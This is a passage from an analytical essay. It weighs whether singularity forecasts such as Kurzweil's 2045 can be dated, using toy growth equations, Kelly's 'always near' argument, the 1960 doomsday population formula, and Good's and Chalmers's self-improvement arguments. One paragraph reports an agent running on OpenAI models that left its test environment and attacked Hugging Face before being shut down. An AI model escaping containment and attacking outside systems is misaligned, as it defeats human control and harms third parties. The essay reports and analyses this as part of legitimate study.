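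Kyle Munkittrick, writing in *Discover*, predicts a "Cybernetic Singularity" in which neither an observer nor the person concerned can tell where the brain's work ends and the computer's begins. He expects this to result from much better connections between brains and machines, and does not claim that the two are inseparable now. The technologist Joi Ito, in *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, proposes that we stop thinking in terms of humans against machines and consider the system that integrates them, which he calls extended intelligence. This is advice about what to study, and an engineer can follow it and still measure the parts separately.

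Lee is closer to the other two conclusions. He thinks it possible but unlikely that machines will stop needing people, and he says that the course of any evolutionary process is very hard to predict. But he still distinguishes between the two sides. He thinks a single human being is far more complex than all the computers on the planet, and he compares people's relationship with their machines to their relationship with their gut bacteria. In an essay for Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* feature, he lists whether machines will match or exceed human intelligence among the questions he has no easy answer to in his book.

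The second conclusion also follows by definition if "human capability" means whatever a person can do with the best available computer. The person can always accept the computer's answer, so the pair need never do worse than the computer alone, and machines can never overtake people. This would be true even if the person only pressed a button. The argument also depends on people knowing when to accept the answer, and whether they do is a question for evidence about people working with AI.

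### A toy model of the loop

Simple equations are enough to test the second and third conclusions. Researchers have used equations in this field before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites, among other works, the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1999 paper "Simple equations for Vinge's technological singularity". The model below is only an illustration with invented numbers.

Let H be human capability and C computer capability. People improve faster when computers are better, and computers improve faster when people are more capable:

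dH/dt = aC

dC/dt = bH

If H starts at 1 and C at 0.1, so that computers begin with a tenth of human capability, and a is 0.05 per year, the results depend on b, the rate at which people improve computers.

| b (per year) | Years until C passes H | Years until C passes the starting value of H | C as a multiple of H in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
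| 0.06 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | never | 15.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.04 | never | 19.1 | 0.9 |

The crossing time T, if there is one, comes from the equation:

tanh(√(ab) × T) = (H₀ − C₀) / (√(b/a) × H₀ − √(a/b) × C₀)

H₀ and C₀ are the starting values, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which stays below 1 however large T becomes. When b is less than or equal to a, the right-hand side is either negative or at least 1, so the equation has no solution for any future date. If C caught up with H, the two would be equal at that moment, and C could move ahead only if b were greater than a. The starting gap affects how long C takes to overtake H, but not whether it does.

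A feedback loop therefore does not rule out computers overtaking people. In this model, people stay ahead only if they gain from computers at least as readily as computers gain from them, and the loop does not guarantee that. Even then, people do not pull away. When b is 0.04, computers settle at about nine-tenths of human capability, and both keep growing at the same rate.

Whether the third conclusion holds depends on b. If a forecaster believes that b is 0.20 and the true value is 10 per cent lower, the crossing comes after 5.6 years instead of the predicted 5.0, which hardly matters. If the forecaster believes that b is 0.06 and the true value is 10 per cent lower, the crossing comes after about 36 years instead of 26.5. If the true value is another 10 per cent lower, the crossing never comes. Errors in measuring capability also matter more when b is low. With b at 0.06, C is within 5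 per cent of H for about 11 years, so two careful observers could date the crossing a decade apart. With b at 0.20, that period lasts about eight months.

Early growth rates can be misleading. When b is 0.05, computer capability at first grows at 50 per cent a year and human capability at half of one per cent. A forecaster who extended both rates would expect computers to catch up in less than five years, but they never do. C's percentage growth is high at first only because C is small compared with H, which drives it, and it falls as C grows. Because each side's growth depends on the other's, extending the two trends separately can give the wrong answer even if the measurements are perfect.

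The model cannot test the first conclusion, because it assumes that people and computers have separate values on one scale. It also leaves out any improvement computers make to themselves without people. If C grew by an additional cC each year, the condition for a crossing would become b + c > a. When b is only slightly below a, even a small amount of self-improvement would then produce a crossing date where the original model gives none.

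### Measuring machines against a fixed human standard

The simplest reply to the feedback-loop argument is to compare computers with a fixed level of human intelligence. Kurzweil does this when he compares machines with human intelligence "today", and in *The Six Epochs* he similarly measures future intelligence against "unaided human intelligence" and against scientists at the time of writing. A fixed baseline makes the comparison definite again. In the toy model, computers pass the starting value of H in every row of the table, including those in which they never pass H itself. The date is also less sensitive to error. Lowering b by 10 per cent from 0.06 delays it by a little over a year, compared with almost ten years for the moving standard.

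This defeats step 5 as it stands. A clean comparison does exist, since anyone can choose a test, record how people did on it without help in 2005, and wait for a machine to do better.

Defenders of the argument can answer that such a comparison may no longer measure what people care about. In 1993, Vinge's doctorate-holder with a workstation could beat unaided people on written intelligence tests, and nobody treated this as the end of the human era. Licklider mentions a geometry program on an IBM 704 that in 1960 proved theorems at about the same pace as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. The program had matched a definite human baseline, and very little changed as a result.

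People usually want to know whether machines will take their work, escape their control, or make decisions they cannot follow. The answers depend on what people will be able to do with the tools they have at the time. When b is 0.05, computers pass the old human standard after about 16 years, but by then people are 41 per cent above it, and they remain ahead. The year in which machines passed the old standard would therefore be mainly of historical interest.

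A fixed baseline is still right for judging particular tasks, but it works less well for a general claim that machines have overtaken humanity. An employer deciding whether a program can do a clerk's present job does not need to know what clerks will be able to do in 2045. The same is true of anyone asking whether machines can do unaided what now takes a team of specialists.

"Unaided" is also hard to define. People in 2005 had search engines, and people long before that had writing and arithmetic. Feynman could not have done the same thinking without paper to write on. Lee adds that the human brain is about 10 per cent smaller than it was 10,000 years ago, and reports the suggestion that people could manage with smaller brains because they had come to rely on external aids. If so, the unaided human of any year is partly a product of earlier tools. Researchers can still choose one year's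 unaided human as a fixed standard, but they cannot use it to find out what human intelligence would have been without technology.

### Vague boundaries and clear cases

Another reply is that the boundary is blurred, but that this matters little. Nobody can say on which day a child becomes an adult, but a five-year-old is clearly a child and a fifty-year-old clearly an adult, so adulthood begins somewhere between those ages. Similarly, computers clearly had less general ability than people in 1960, and machines would clearly have overtaken people if they one day did every kind of intellectual work better than any person with any tool. A historian could then give a range of years for the change, and a forecaster might give one in advance. Altman reported a vague but still informative range in 2017, when he wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley about when people and machines would merge,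 or when something else would surpass people, fell between 2025 and 2075.

Tyler argues that there is no such thing as "human-level" intelligence, because human ability varies enormously and jobs differ even more in how much of it they require. Machines therefore take over work gradually, and many people hold jobs that much less intelligent machines could do. This counts against a single overtaking year, but people could still date the takeover of particular jobs or describe what the end of the process would look like.

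The vagueness reply requires a later time when machines are clearly ahead of people, and there may be no such time if the two merge first. People were evidently ahead in 1960, but after a merger there would be no separate people and machines to compare. The reply is therefore strong against someone who expects a gradual change in which people and machines stay distinct, but weak against someone who expects a complete merger.

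People may also disagree about the criterion, which more precise measurement would not settle. Altman said in 2017 that the merge had already begun. Alex Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, was fairly sure that it had not. Hudson also distinguished the merge from the singularity. He described the singularity as the point when machine intelligence improves too fast for prediction to be worthwhile, and the merge as the point when human intelligence starts to accelerate, which assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

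A similar disagreement arose in 2026. Altman had written the year before that "the singularity happens bit by bit", in a post quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he told a podcast in July 2026 that it had arrived and that "this is the moment". A few days earlier, the public had learned that an agent running on two OpenAI models had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, agreed that the singularity would involve AI escaping control. But he said that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Altman and Jackson could agree about everything the agent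 did and still disagree about whether the singularity had begun.

### Whether biology limits the human side

The second conclusion, that machines never overtake people, holds only if human capability keeps rising for as long as computer capability does. Biology may prevent this. Engelbart observed in his 1962 report that people act on the world only through limited motor channels, using information from limited senses. Kurzweil writes that the brain's basic operations are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits.

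If human capability, H, stops growing in the toy model when it reaches 2, twice its starting value, while computers continue to improve at the rate bH, computers eventually pass people. This takes about 27 years with b at 0.05 and about 33 with b at 0.04. Without the cap, it would never happen at either value. A higher cap delays the crossing but cannot prevent it, as long as people keep improving computers.

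A cap would also weaken the first conclusion. As computers did more of the work, the human contribution would become easier to identify, because it would be confined to a few remaining functions. In 1960, Licklider described some large computer-centred installations where the operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He did not count these as symbiosis. The human and computer contributions may therefore blend for a time and later become distinguishable again.

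Engineers might raise the cap by connecting computers directly to the brain. Vinge proposed research on this in 1993. He thought that a connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but that it would require placing a very large number of electrodes with extreme precision. Adding a fast channel without giving up an existing one would be much harder still. The Debrief reports that Altman's venture in this field, Merge Labs, reached a valuation of $850 million before it had fully launched, which shows that investors are interested but doesn't show that the company has a working connection.

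A different answer is that people can do much more through the same narrow channels. Typing a sentence takes as long as it did forty years ago, but a sentence typed to a capable program can now set off hours of work. Engelbart studied how people reach their present effectiveness because he expected to find ways to improve it, despite their limited senses and muscles. Groups may also gain where individuals do not. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) ends with the sentence "No mind is an island", and Lee thinks people are getting smarter collectively, "if not individually".

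These answers show that human capability can rise a long way without any change in the brain, but not that it can rise indefinitely or as fast as that of computers. If a program does hours of work for each sentence a person types, it is not obvious that the increase counts as human capability. Anyone who counts it that way is again using the definition under which people cannot fall behind.

### How much of the argument Kurzweil accepts

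Kurzweil agrees with much of the feedback-loop argument, though he is its natural target. His law of accelerating returns includes step 1. He fully accepts step 2, and expects people to become vastly more intelligent by merging with their machines. He also accepts a version of step 3. In *The Six Epochs* he writes that there will be "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine", and that people will be indistinguishable from their technology before the middle of the century. In 2005 he thought the transition was already in its early stages.

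Kurzweil disagrees with the argument's defenders about what can be measured as people and computers improve together. His calculation counts operations per second, and those in neurons can be distinguished from those in circuits, even if both belong to one person. He predicts, for example, that by the end of the century the non-biological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. Two people who disagree about where a mind ends could still agree on the total for the circuits. The feedback-loop argument therefore doesn't rule out 2045 as a forecast of hardware, though the date may face other objections.

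The argument rules out 2045 as the date when computers overtake people, but Kurzweil does not present it that way. If the circuits are part of the people who use them, growth in the non-biological part is growth in human intelligence, so computers have not overtaken people. The argument applies more directly to his earlier date of 2029, by which he expects computers to pass the Turing test, because that test compares two separate parties. The result could depend on whether the human contestants, or the judges, may use computers of their own.

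Kurzweil also writes that the change in 2045 will appear to rupture human history from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity", although mathematically there is no discontinuity. On his account, people who had added to their own minds year by year would have kept up with the change, and it would look abrupt only to someone who had stayed close to the fixed baseline.

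## The argument that a smooth growth curve has no special year

Kurzweil accepts that the growth he describes has no mathematical break in 2045. Some critics argue that this undermines the date, because nothing on a smooth curve with the same shape everywhere distinguishes 2045 from 2025 or 1985. This objection is separate from the feedback-loop argument and would apply even if everyone agreed on how to measure the growth.

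### The singularity that is always near

The American technology writer Kevin Kelly published the best-known version of the argument in 2006, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He reposted it in 2026 because people still believed they were living through a singularity, which he calls "an ongoing illusion". Tim Tyler says he had already made the point in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, and he credits Lyle Burkhead with an earlier version. Tyler expects that nobody will look back and give the singularity a date. He also says that technology has already transformed human life irreversibly and will probably do so again.

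The mathematics is short. If a quantity x grows exponentially at rate k, its value s years later is:

x(t + s) = exp(ks) × x(t)

Moving any number of years along an exponential curve multiplies every value by the same number, so the shape stays the same. The place where the curve seems to take off therefore depends on where the chart ends. If the vertical axis stops at the latest value, the curve always reaches a tenth of the chart's height 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge. With a two-year doubling time, growth seems to take off in about 1999 on a chart drawn in 2006, and in about 2019 on one drawn in 2026. Kelly credits Philip Winston with a series of pictures that show this. Each time Winston extends the curve by ten years, the part that had looked vertical looks flat.

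Kelly also cited Kevin Drum, a political blogger who mostly agreed with Kurzweil. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Drum complained that Kurzweil's chart of major events, "Countdown to Singularity", stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week. Kelly concluded that the chart puts the singularity at "now" and would have done so at almost any time in history. He imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the same graph in 1800 and finding the singularity due immediately.

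The chart's axes explain Drum's result. Both are logarithmic. One shows how long ago an event happened, and the other shows the gap between that event and the next. On a straight line with the slope of Kurzweil's, the gap is a fixed fraction of the time before the present. Drum's figures give a gap of a week about a month before the present, so that fraction is roughly a quarter. The gap must shrink to nothing at the present because the chart measures time backwards from there.

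However, the Franklin example goes too far. On Drum's line, events around 1800 are about fifty years apart, so if Franklin had plotted the same events, he would have seen the gaps shrink to that length and then level off. He would have found a singularity in 1800 only by adding recent events that seemed important then but that later compilers left out. He might well have done so, but then the singularity would have seemed near because of the events he chose, not because of exponential growth.

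Kelly considered another argument more important, that people inside a transition cannot perceive it because they can recognise the new level only once they have reached it. He gave speech and writing as examples, and imagined a caveman at a campfire failing to convince his friends that they had started to talk.

Speech and writing developed slowly, speech over many generations. But people who read about Hiroshima in August 1945 knew at once that war had changed, and a transformation within one lifetime might also be obvious to people who remember what came before it. Kelly writes in a 2026 note that the singularity will seem to be approaching even if the "shift point" is already past. If there is a shift point, historians might be able to date it even if nobody noticed it at the time.

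### Kurzweil's reply and what it leaves of 2045

Kurzweil replied to Kelly on 3 May 2006 in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, having already answered Drum by email. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a logarithmic time axis that counts back from the present cannot continue into the future. To extrapolate, a forecaster has to plot time on an ordinary scale and the growing quantity on a logarithmic one, and show that there are technologies to sustain the growth. Kurzweil said the chart was only meant to show that change had accelerated in the past.

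Kurzweil is right that the line cannot be extended into the future, and his calculation of 2045 doesn't use the chart. But that makes the title "Countdown to Singularity" misleading, since the chart cannot show a future date to count down to.

Kurzweil also said that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where density is large but finite and it is difficult to see past the boundary. He thought people could still reason about what lies beyond. The comparison fits Kelly's view rather well because, according to general relativity, an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon.

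His strongest reply was that smooth growth can still reach a level that transforms the world. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network went from 10 million nodes to 20 million, 40 million and 80 million. The curve looked the same on a logarithmic chart, but the consequences were far greater.

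Kelly had also doubted whether humans are smart enough to build minds smarter than their own. Kurzweil replied with his book's forecast that brain science would show engineers how. But he conceded Kelly's main point, writing that "the singularity is not a discrete event" and that the growth is smooth.

2045 is then the year in which a smooth curve crosses a chosen level. Such a date can be meaningful if something outside the curve justifies the level. In the Arpanet example, the number of people in the world provides that justification. Ten million computers matter more than 10,000 because they are enough for a noticeable share of the households and businesses that might use them. Kurzweil's reply to Kelly supports the possibility of a special year better than it supports his choice of 2045. He has a similar outside standard for the early 2030s, the capacity of all human brains, but in the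 reply he gives none for the billionfold multiple that produces the 2045 date.

### Formulas that do reach infinity

Kelly's objection fails for some kinds of growth, because their formulas contain a date. Suppose that a quantity x grows according to:

dx/dt = kx^(1+ε)

If ε is zero, this is exponential growth. If ε is greater than zero, the percentage growth rate rises as x rises. Starting from x₀, the solution is:

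x(t) = (x₀^(−ε) − εkt)^(−1/ε)

The bracket reaches zero, and x becomes infinite, at:

t = 1/(εkx₀^ε)

The growth rate at the start is kx₀^ε, so the time to infinity is one divided by the product of ε and that rate. In the table, k = 0.1 and x₀ = 1, so all three quantities initially grow at 10 per cent a year.

| Years from start | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 10 |
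| 10 | 2.7 | 2.9 | infinite |
| 50 | 148 | 1,024 | – |
| 90 | 8,103 | 10,000,000,000 | – |
| 100 | 22,026 | infinite | – |

When ε is 1, the curve is a hyperbola that goes to infinity in year 10. When ε is 0.1, it goes to infinity in year 100, and when ε is zero it never does. Each curve in the last two columns therefore approaches a particular date, and rescaling the chart cannot remove that date.

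That date is hard to estimate. After ten years, the first two columns differ by less than 6 per cent, although one reaches infinity in year 100 and the other never does, so an observer with rough data could not tell them apart. The date is also very sensitive to ε. An observer who measured 0.05 when the true value was 0.1 would expect infinity in year 200.

A rising growth rate does not guarantee a date for a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, growth would always be faster than exponential, but the capability would still be finite in every month.

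### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The most famous formula with a built-in date concerns human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper from the University of Illinois published in *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted them to:

N = K/τ^k

N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left before the formula reaches infinity. The best fit gave K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.990 and a final date of 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. Because k is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, according to the formula. It matched the 24 estimates to within about 7 per cent on average.

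The paper gave a reason for growth of this kind. Most animals compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as they become more crowded. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment. The authors therefore assumed that births minus deaths, per person, would rise as the population rose:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

This is the general equation above, with ε slightly greater than 1.

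The choice of an exact day was partly a joke. The fit was uncertain by 5.5 years either way, and the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek" and notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. But the date did not move with the observer as Kelly's does. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population figures available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

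The next table compares the formula with United Nations population estimates, rounded to the nearest 0.1 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, the population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the final date. Soon afterwards, the formula's prediction exceeded the actual population. For 7 October 2026, five weeks before the final date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the actual number is about 8.3 billion.

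The failure is visible much earlier in the growth rates. To stay on the curve, the population had to grow by 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2.1 per cent in 1980, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s, then fell, and is now below 1 per cent. The formula was therefore wrong about the direction of the growth rate for about two decades before it was wrong about the number of people, and in 1990 its totals still looked accurate.

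The immediate cause was that people had fewer children as child mortality fell, women spent longer in education and contraception became easier to get. The 1960 paper did not treat food as the limit, and said jokingly that future generations would be "squeezed to death" before they could starve. It proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold families to just over two children. The world average is now close to that figure, largely because of parents' decisions, which the equation left out.

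In *1960*, Alexander (2019) says the singularity was "cancelled" in the year of the slowdown. In his account, more people had produced more technology, which supported more people. This loop weakened once population growth slowed. Industrial machinery made up for some of the missing labour but did not replace the missing researchers. Alexander suggests that AI could restart the loop by letting money buy research directly, without waiting for children to grow up.

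The 1960 formula did imply that the growth pattern of the previous two thousand years had to end before late 2026, because no population can be infinite. The pattern ended undramatically, more than fifty years before that date. A formula that reaches infinity at a finite date sets a latest possible end for the pattern it describes, but the pattern may end long before then.

### Whether machine intelligence grows in this way

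Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubted that machine intelligence would follow any such formula. In January 2018 he wrote four posts on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, beginning with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He argued that a literal singularity requires growth faster than any exponential, and that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows like that. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, later by 0.01, then by 0.1 and then by 1. He agreed that growth rates could not rise for ever, but thought the real question was whether they could still reach 10 or 100 per cent a year.

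Christiano is right about the history, so Felten's general claim is too strong. But the argument against a literal infinity still holds, because the longest-running example of such growth stopped.

In his second post for Princeton CITP, Felten discussed ordinary exponential growth, noting that a savings account paying 1 per cent grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. Computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over fifty years, which he considered important but not a change in the nature of human existence. He then showed that chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, had risen in a nearly straight line for over thirty years, although the programs' hardware and algorithms had improved exponentially.

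Felten thought that designing better machines might be like chess. If the rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, then intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Machines would improve themselves without an explosion. He found this plausible but did not claim to have shown it.

Readers replied that the straight line depended on the scale. Felten conceded in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that exponentiating a measure can turn linear growth into exponential growth, and that taking its logarithm can do the reverse. He defended Elo as the natural scale because chess officials had long used it to define classes of player at equal intervals. He also cited an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,600. The best programs were then at 3,400 to 3,500, so either version of the curve would soon level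 off.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that Elo is not clearly the right scale. Elo is the logarithm of a simpler measure based on the odds that one player beats another, and chess programs have improved exponentially on that measure. This weakens Felten's analogy, because the contrast between exponential inputs and linear outputs comes partly from the choice of units.

A finite-time singularity is harder to remove by changing units, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Switching to a measure with an upper limit can remove it. For example, engineers might measure a system by how long it runs between mistakes. If it stops making mistakes altogether, that time becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100 per cent. The date is still real, but it only marks when the machine becomes reliable at one kind of task.

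Felten's final argument, in *Singularity Skepticism 4*, was about tasks such as recognising images, where researchers count errors. If the human error rate is constant and the machine's falls exponentially, the machine adds nothing until its error rate drops below the human one. After that, the benefit rises quickly and levels off as errors approach zero. If the machine's error rate halves every year, half of the total possible improvement comes within a year of the machine overtaking people, and seven-eighths within three years.

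Felten offered this as evidence against an explosion, but it also shows how a smooth curve can have a special year. The machine's error rate has no break in it, but the year it crosses the human level is special, just as the Arpanet's growth mattered more once the network reached the size of a society. One commenter asked whether a sudden step was not a kind of singularity. It might be for a single task, but each task would have its own year, and together the steps could add up to a gradual change.

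### A dated model of self-improving AI

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, built a model in which machine intelligence does reach infinity. While people do the engineering, the level of AI, A, grows exponentially. Its growth rate depends on human intelligence, I, which stays constant:

dA/dt = kIA

Once A equals I, the AI replaces the human engineers, so A takes the place of I:

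dA/dt = kA²

In Kendiukhov's model, growth is exponential at first and then hyperbolic. As an illustration, he used processor speed as a rough measure of intelligence and assumed that it doubles every 18 months. He took the human brain to be a hundred times as fast as the largest computers of the time. With these figures, the exponential stage lasts about 10 years and the hyperbolic stage about 2, so the singularity comes after roughly 12 years, in about 2032.

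The date depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's speed and on the exponent in the growth equation. The estimates of speed that Kendiukhov cites run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second. At the low end, supercomputers had overtaken the brain long before 2020, and no explosion had followed. At the high end, his equations give about 2062. If A² becomes A^1.1 and the growth rate doesn't jump when the AI takes over, the final stage lasts almost 22 years instead of 2. Kendiukhov notes that if growth depends on A log A, the singularity never comes, and that present growth rates cannot show which equation is right.

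*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a more basic objection to equations like Kendiukhov's, which assume that each improvement takes effect instantly. In practice, it takes time to design a chip, manufacture it or train a model. If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity. Infinitely many rounds could fit into four years if they lasted two years, one year, six months and so on, but the paper describes such unlimited shortening as very unlikely. It concludes that self-improvement could still produce dangerously fast growth, but probably without a date at which the formula reaches infinity.

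Kendiukhov suggests looking for an upward bend on a logarithmic chart, which might be an early sign that hyperbolic growth has begun. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* suggests that such a bend could also occur because investors invest heavily in AI once it becomes useful enough to attract them.

In the half-joking blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, from early 2026, Pedersen checked five sets of AI data for growth that would become infinite on a specific date. Only the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour showed this pattern, with the date falling on a Tuesday in 2034. Straight lines fitted the other four sets better. Pedersen concluded that human excitement was accelerating while the machines improved steadily.

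The result is weaker than it sounds, for three reasons. Pedersen took the logarithm of the amount of AI output that a dollar buys before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential growth. Test scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, and one series had only two data points. A more useful finding came from fitting all five series together, when the best-fitting date was always the latest in the range he searched.

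### New rules at an ordinary point on the curve

A smooth curve can still have a special year if the system it describes goes through a phase change, as water does when it turns to steam. When Kelly reposted his essay in 2026, a reader named Michael objected in the comments that such changes are about new rules, not the rate of growth. A quantity can change continuously while the system's behaviour shifts abruptly, so the lack of a special point in the growth rate is no evidence for or against a coming shift. Kelly agreed, admitting that he had confused the phase change with the intelligence explosion that might cause it, and wrote that "we could have a phase transition any day now".

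The concession is smaller than it looks, because the 2006 essay already said that the real change would be in "the rules of the game". But it does limit Kelly's main argument. Although he can still deny that exponential growth singles out a year, he can no longer conclude from this that no year is special.

The objection does not support the 2045 date either. A kettle heated at a constant rate boils at a definite time, which a cook can predict from the starting temperature, the kettle's power and the boiling point of water. Kurzweil has a starting value and a growth rate. To predict a phase change, he would also need to know the level of computing at which it occurs, which nobody has measured.

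## The argument that machines will come to improve themselves without people

The best-known candidate for a level of computing that would change how progress works is when machines can do AI research on their own. Until then, every improvement in computers depends on human researchers, who think no faster than their predecessors did. People who make this argument can accept that humans and computers have improved each other for decades, but they expect this mutual improvement to end and regard its end as the turning point.

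### Good's argument, premise by premise

I. J. Good published the argument in 1965. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the central passage, which takes four steps:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
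4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, and few people would dispute step 2. Step 3 relies on the unstated assumption that if people managed to build this machine, and it designs machines better than people do, it should be able to build something better than itself. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) recalls Good's conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans need to make.

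Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good's "unquestionably" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They point out that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process has to wait for something that machines cannot speed up.

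### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), so that readers could see which step they disagreed with. He distinguished three levels. AI is machine intelligence at or above the human level. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

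1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops machines or people from using their abilities, such as a war or a decision not to build the next machine.

Chalmers supported the first premise partly by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and inferring that engineers ought to be able to produce something comparable. For the second, he argued that whoever builds human-level AI will probably use a method that they can improve with better algorithms or more computing power. Some methods lack this potential. Human reproduction, for example, creates human minds, but parents cannot refine the process to create superhuman ones.

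The third premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a machine 10 per cent better than its designer can make a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and the gains never shrink as they did in the example above. Good had taken the thesis for granted, but Chalmers treated it as an explicit assumption that could be false.

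Neither version of the argument supports a date of 2045. Chalmers's "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades or perhaps years. The argument orders the events and limits the gaps between them, so it is compatible with a turning point in 2030 or 2200.

### What changes when people leave the loop

Good's turning point can be tested by whether an AI company's models would keep improving at the same pace if its researchers went home for a year. As long as they would not, people are part of the process, however hard it may be to say how large a part. If they ever would, the machines' contribution has become separate from people's, and anyone with access to the company could find this out. The test does not require measuring people and machines separately on a single scale, which no one can do according to the feedback-loop argument.

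There is also reason to expect a large change. Under Amdahl's law in computing, the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the speed of the whole. The table shows a hypothetical example in which machines do their share of the research a hundred times as fast as people would.

| Share of the work that machines do | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
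| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the last 1 per cent of the work doubles the speed, as much as automating the first 50 per cent does. A faster machine makes little difference while people still do half the work, and its full speed counts only once they do none of it. The news site The Decoder reports an early sign of this at the AI company Anthropic, where human review has become the bottleneck now that AI writes most of the code.

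This is a good answer to the claim that no turning point could exist, but it does not make the turning point sharp. A company could pass through 80, 95 and 99 per cent over several years, speeding up all the way. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts something similar, with the effective workforce of each leading laboratory growing from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands as AI systems join the human staff. Historians might agree on the decade of the change but not the year. "Work" in the table also has to include waiting for chips and experiments. If this waiting takes a tenth of the time and machines cannot shorten it, research can never go more than ten times as fast.

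Kurzweil accepts that people slow AI development. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes his 2024 book as saying that cutting them out of it "will unlock stunning rates of progress", because computers are so much faster than humans. In the same book, he expects people to merge with AI.

The two statements are compatible if machines do all the research and people receive the benefits through connections to their brains. But his dates make this combination awkward, because he expects human-level machines in 2029 and the brain connections during the 2030s. If people stop taking part in the research soon after 2029, machines will improve on their own for some years, at what he calls stunning rates, before anyone merges with them. During those years people and machines would be clearly distinct, and people would later join machines already far ahead of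 them.

Merging with machines might not give people back a role in the process either. According to Kurzweil, neurons are millions of times slower than circuits, so a merged researcher whose biological part had to approve each step would fall behind one that skipped the approval. His remark therefore suggests a turning point well before 2045, which his hardware calculation does not include.

### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

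Whether progress would accelerate if machines worked alone depends on the returns to research effort. The return is the number of times capability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. A return of 2 means capability doubles twice, while a return of 0.5 means research must double twice for capability to double once.

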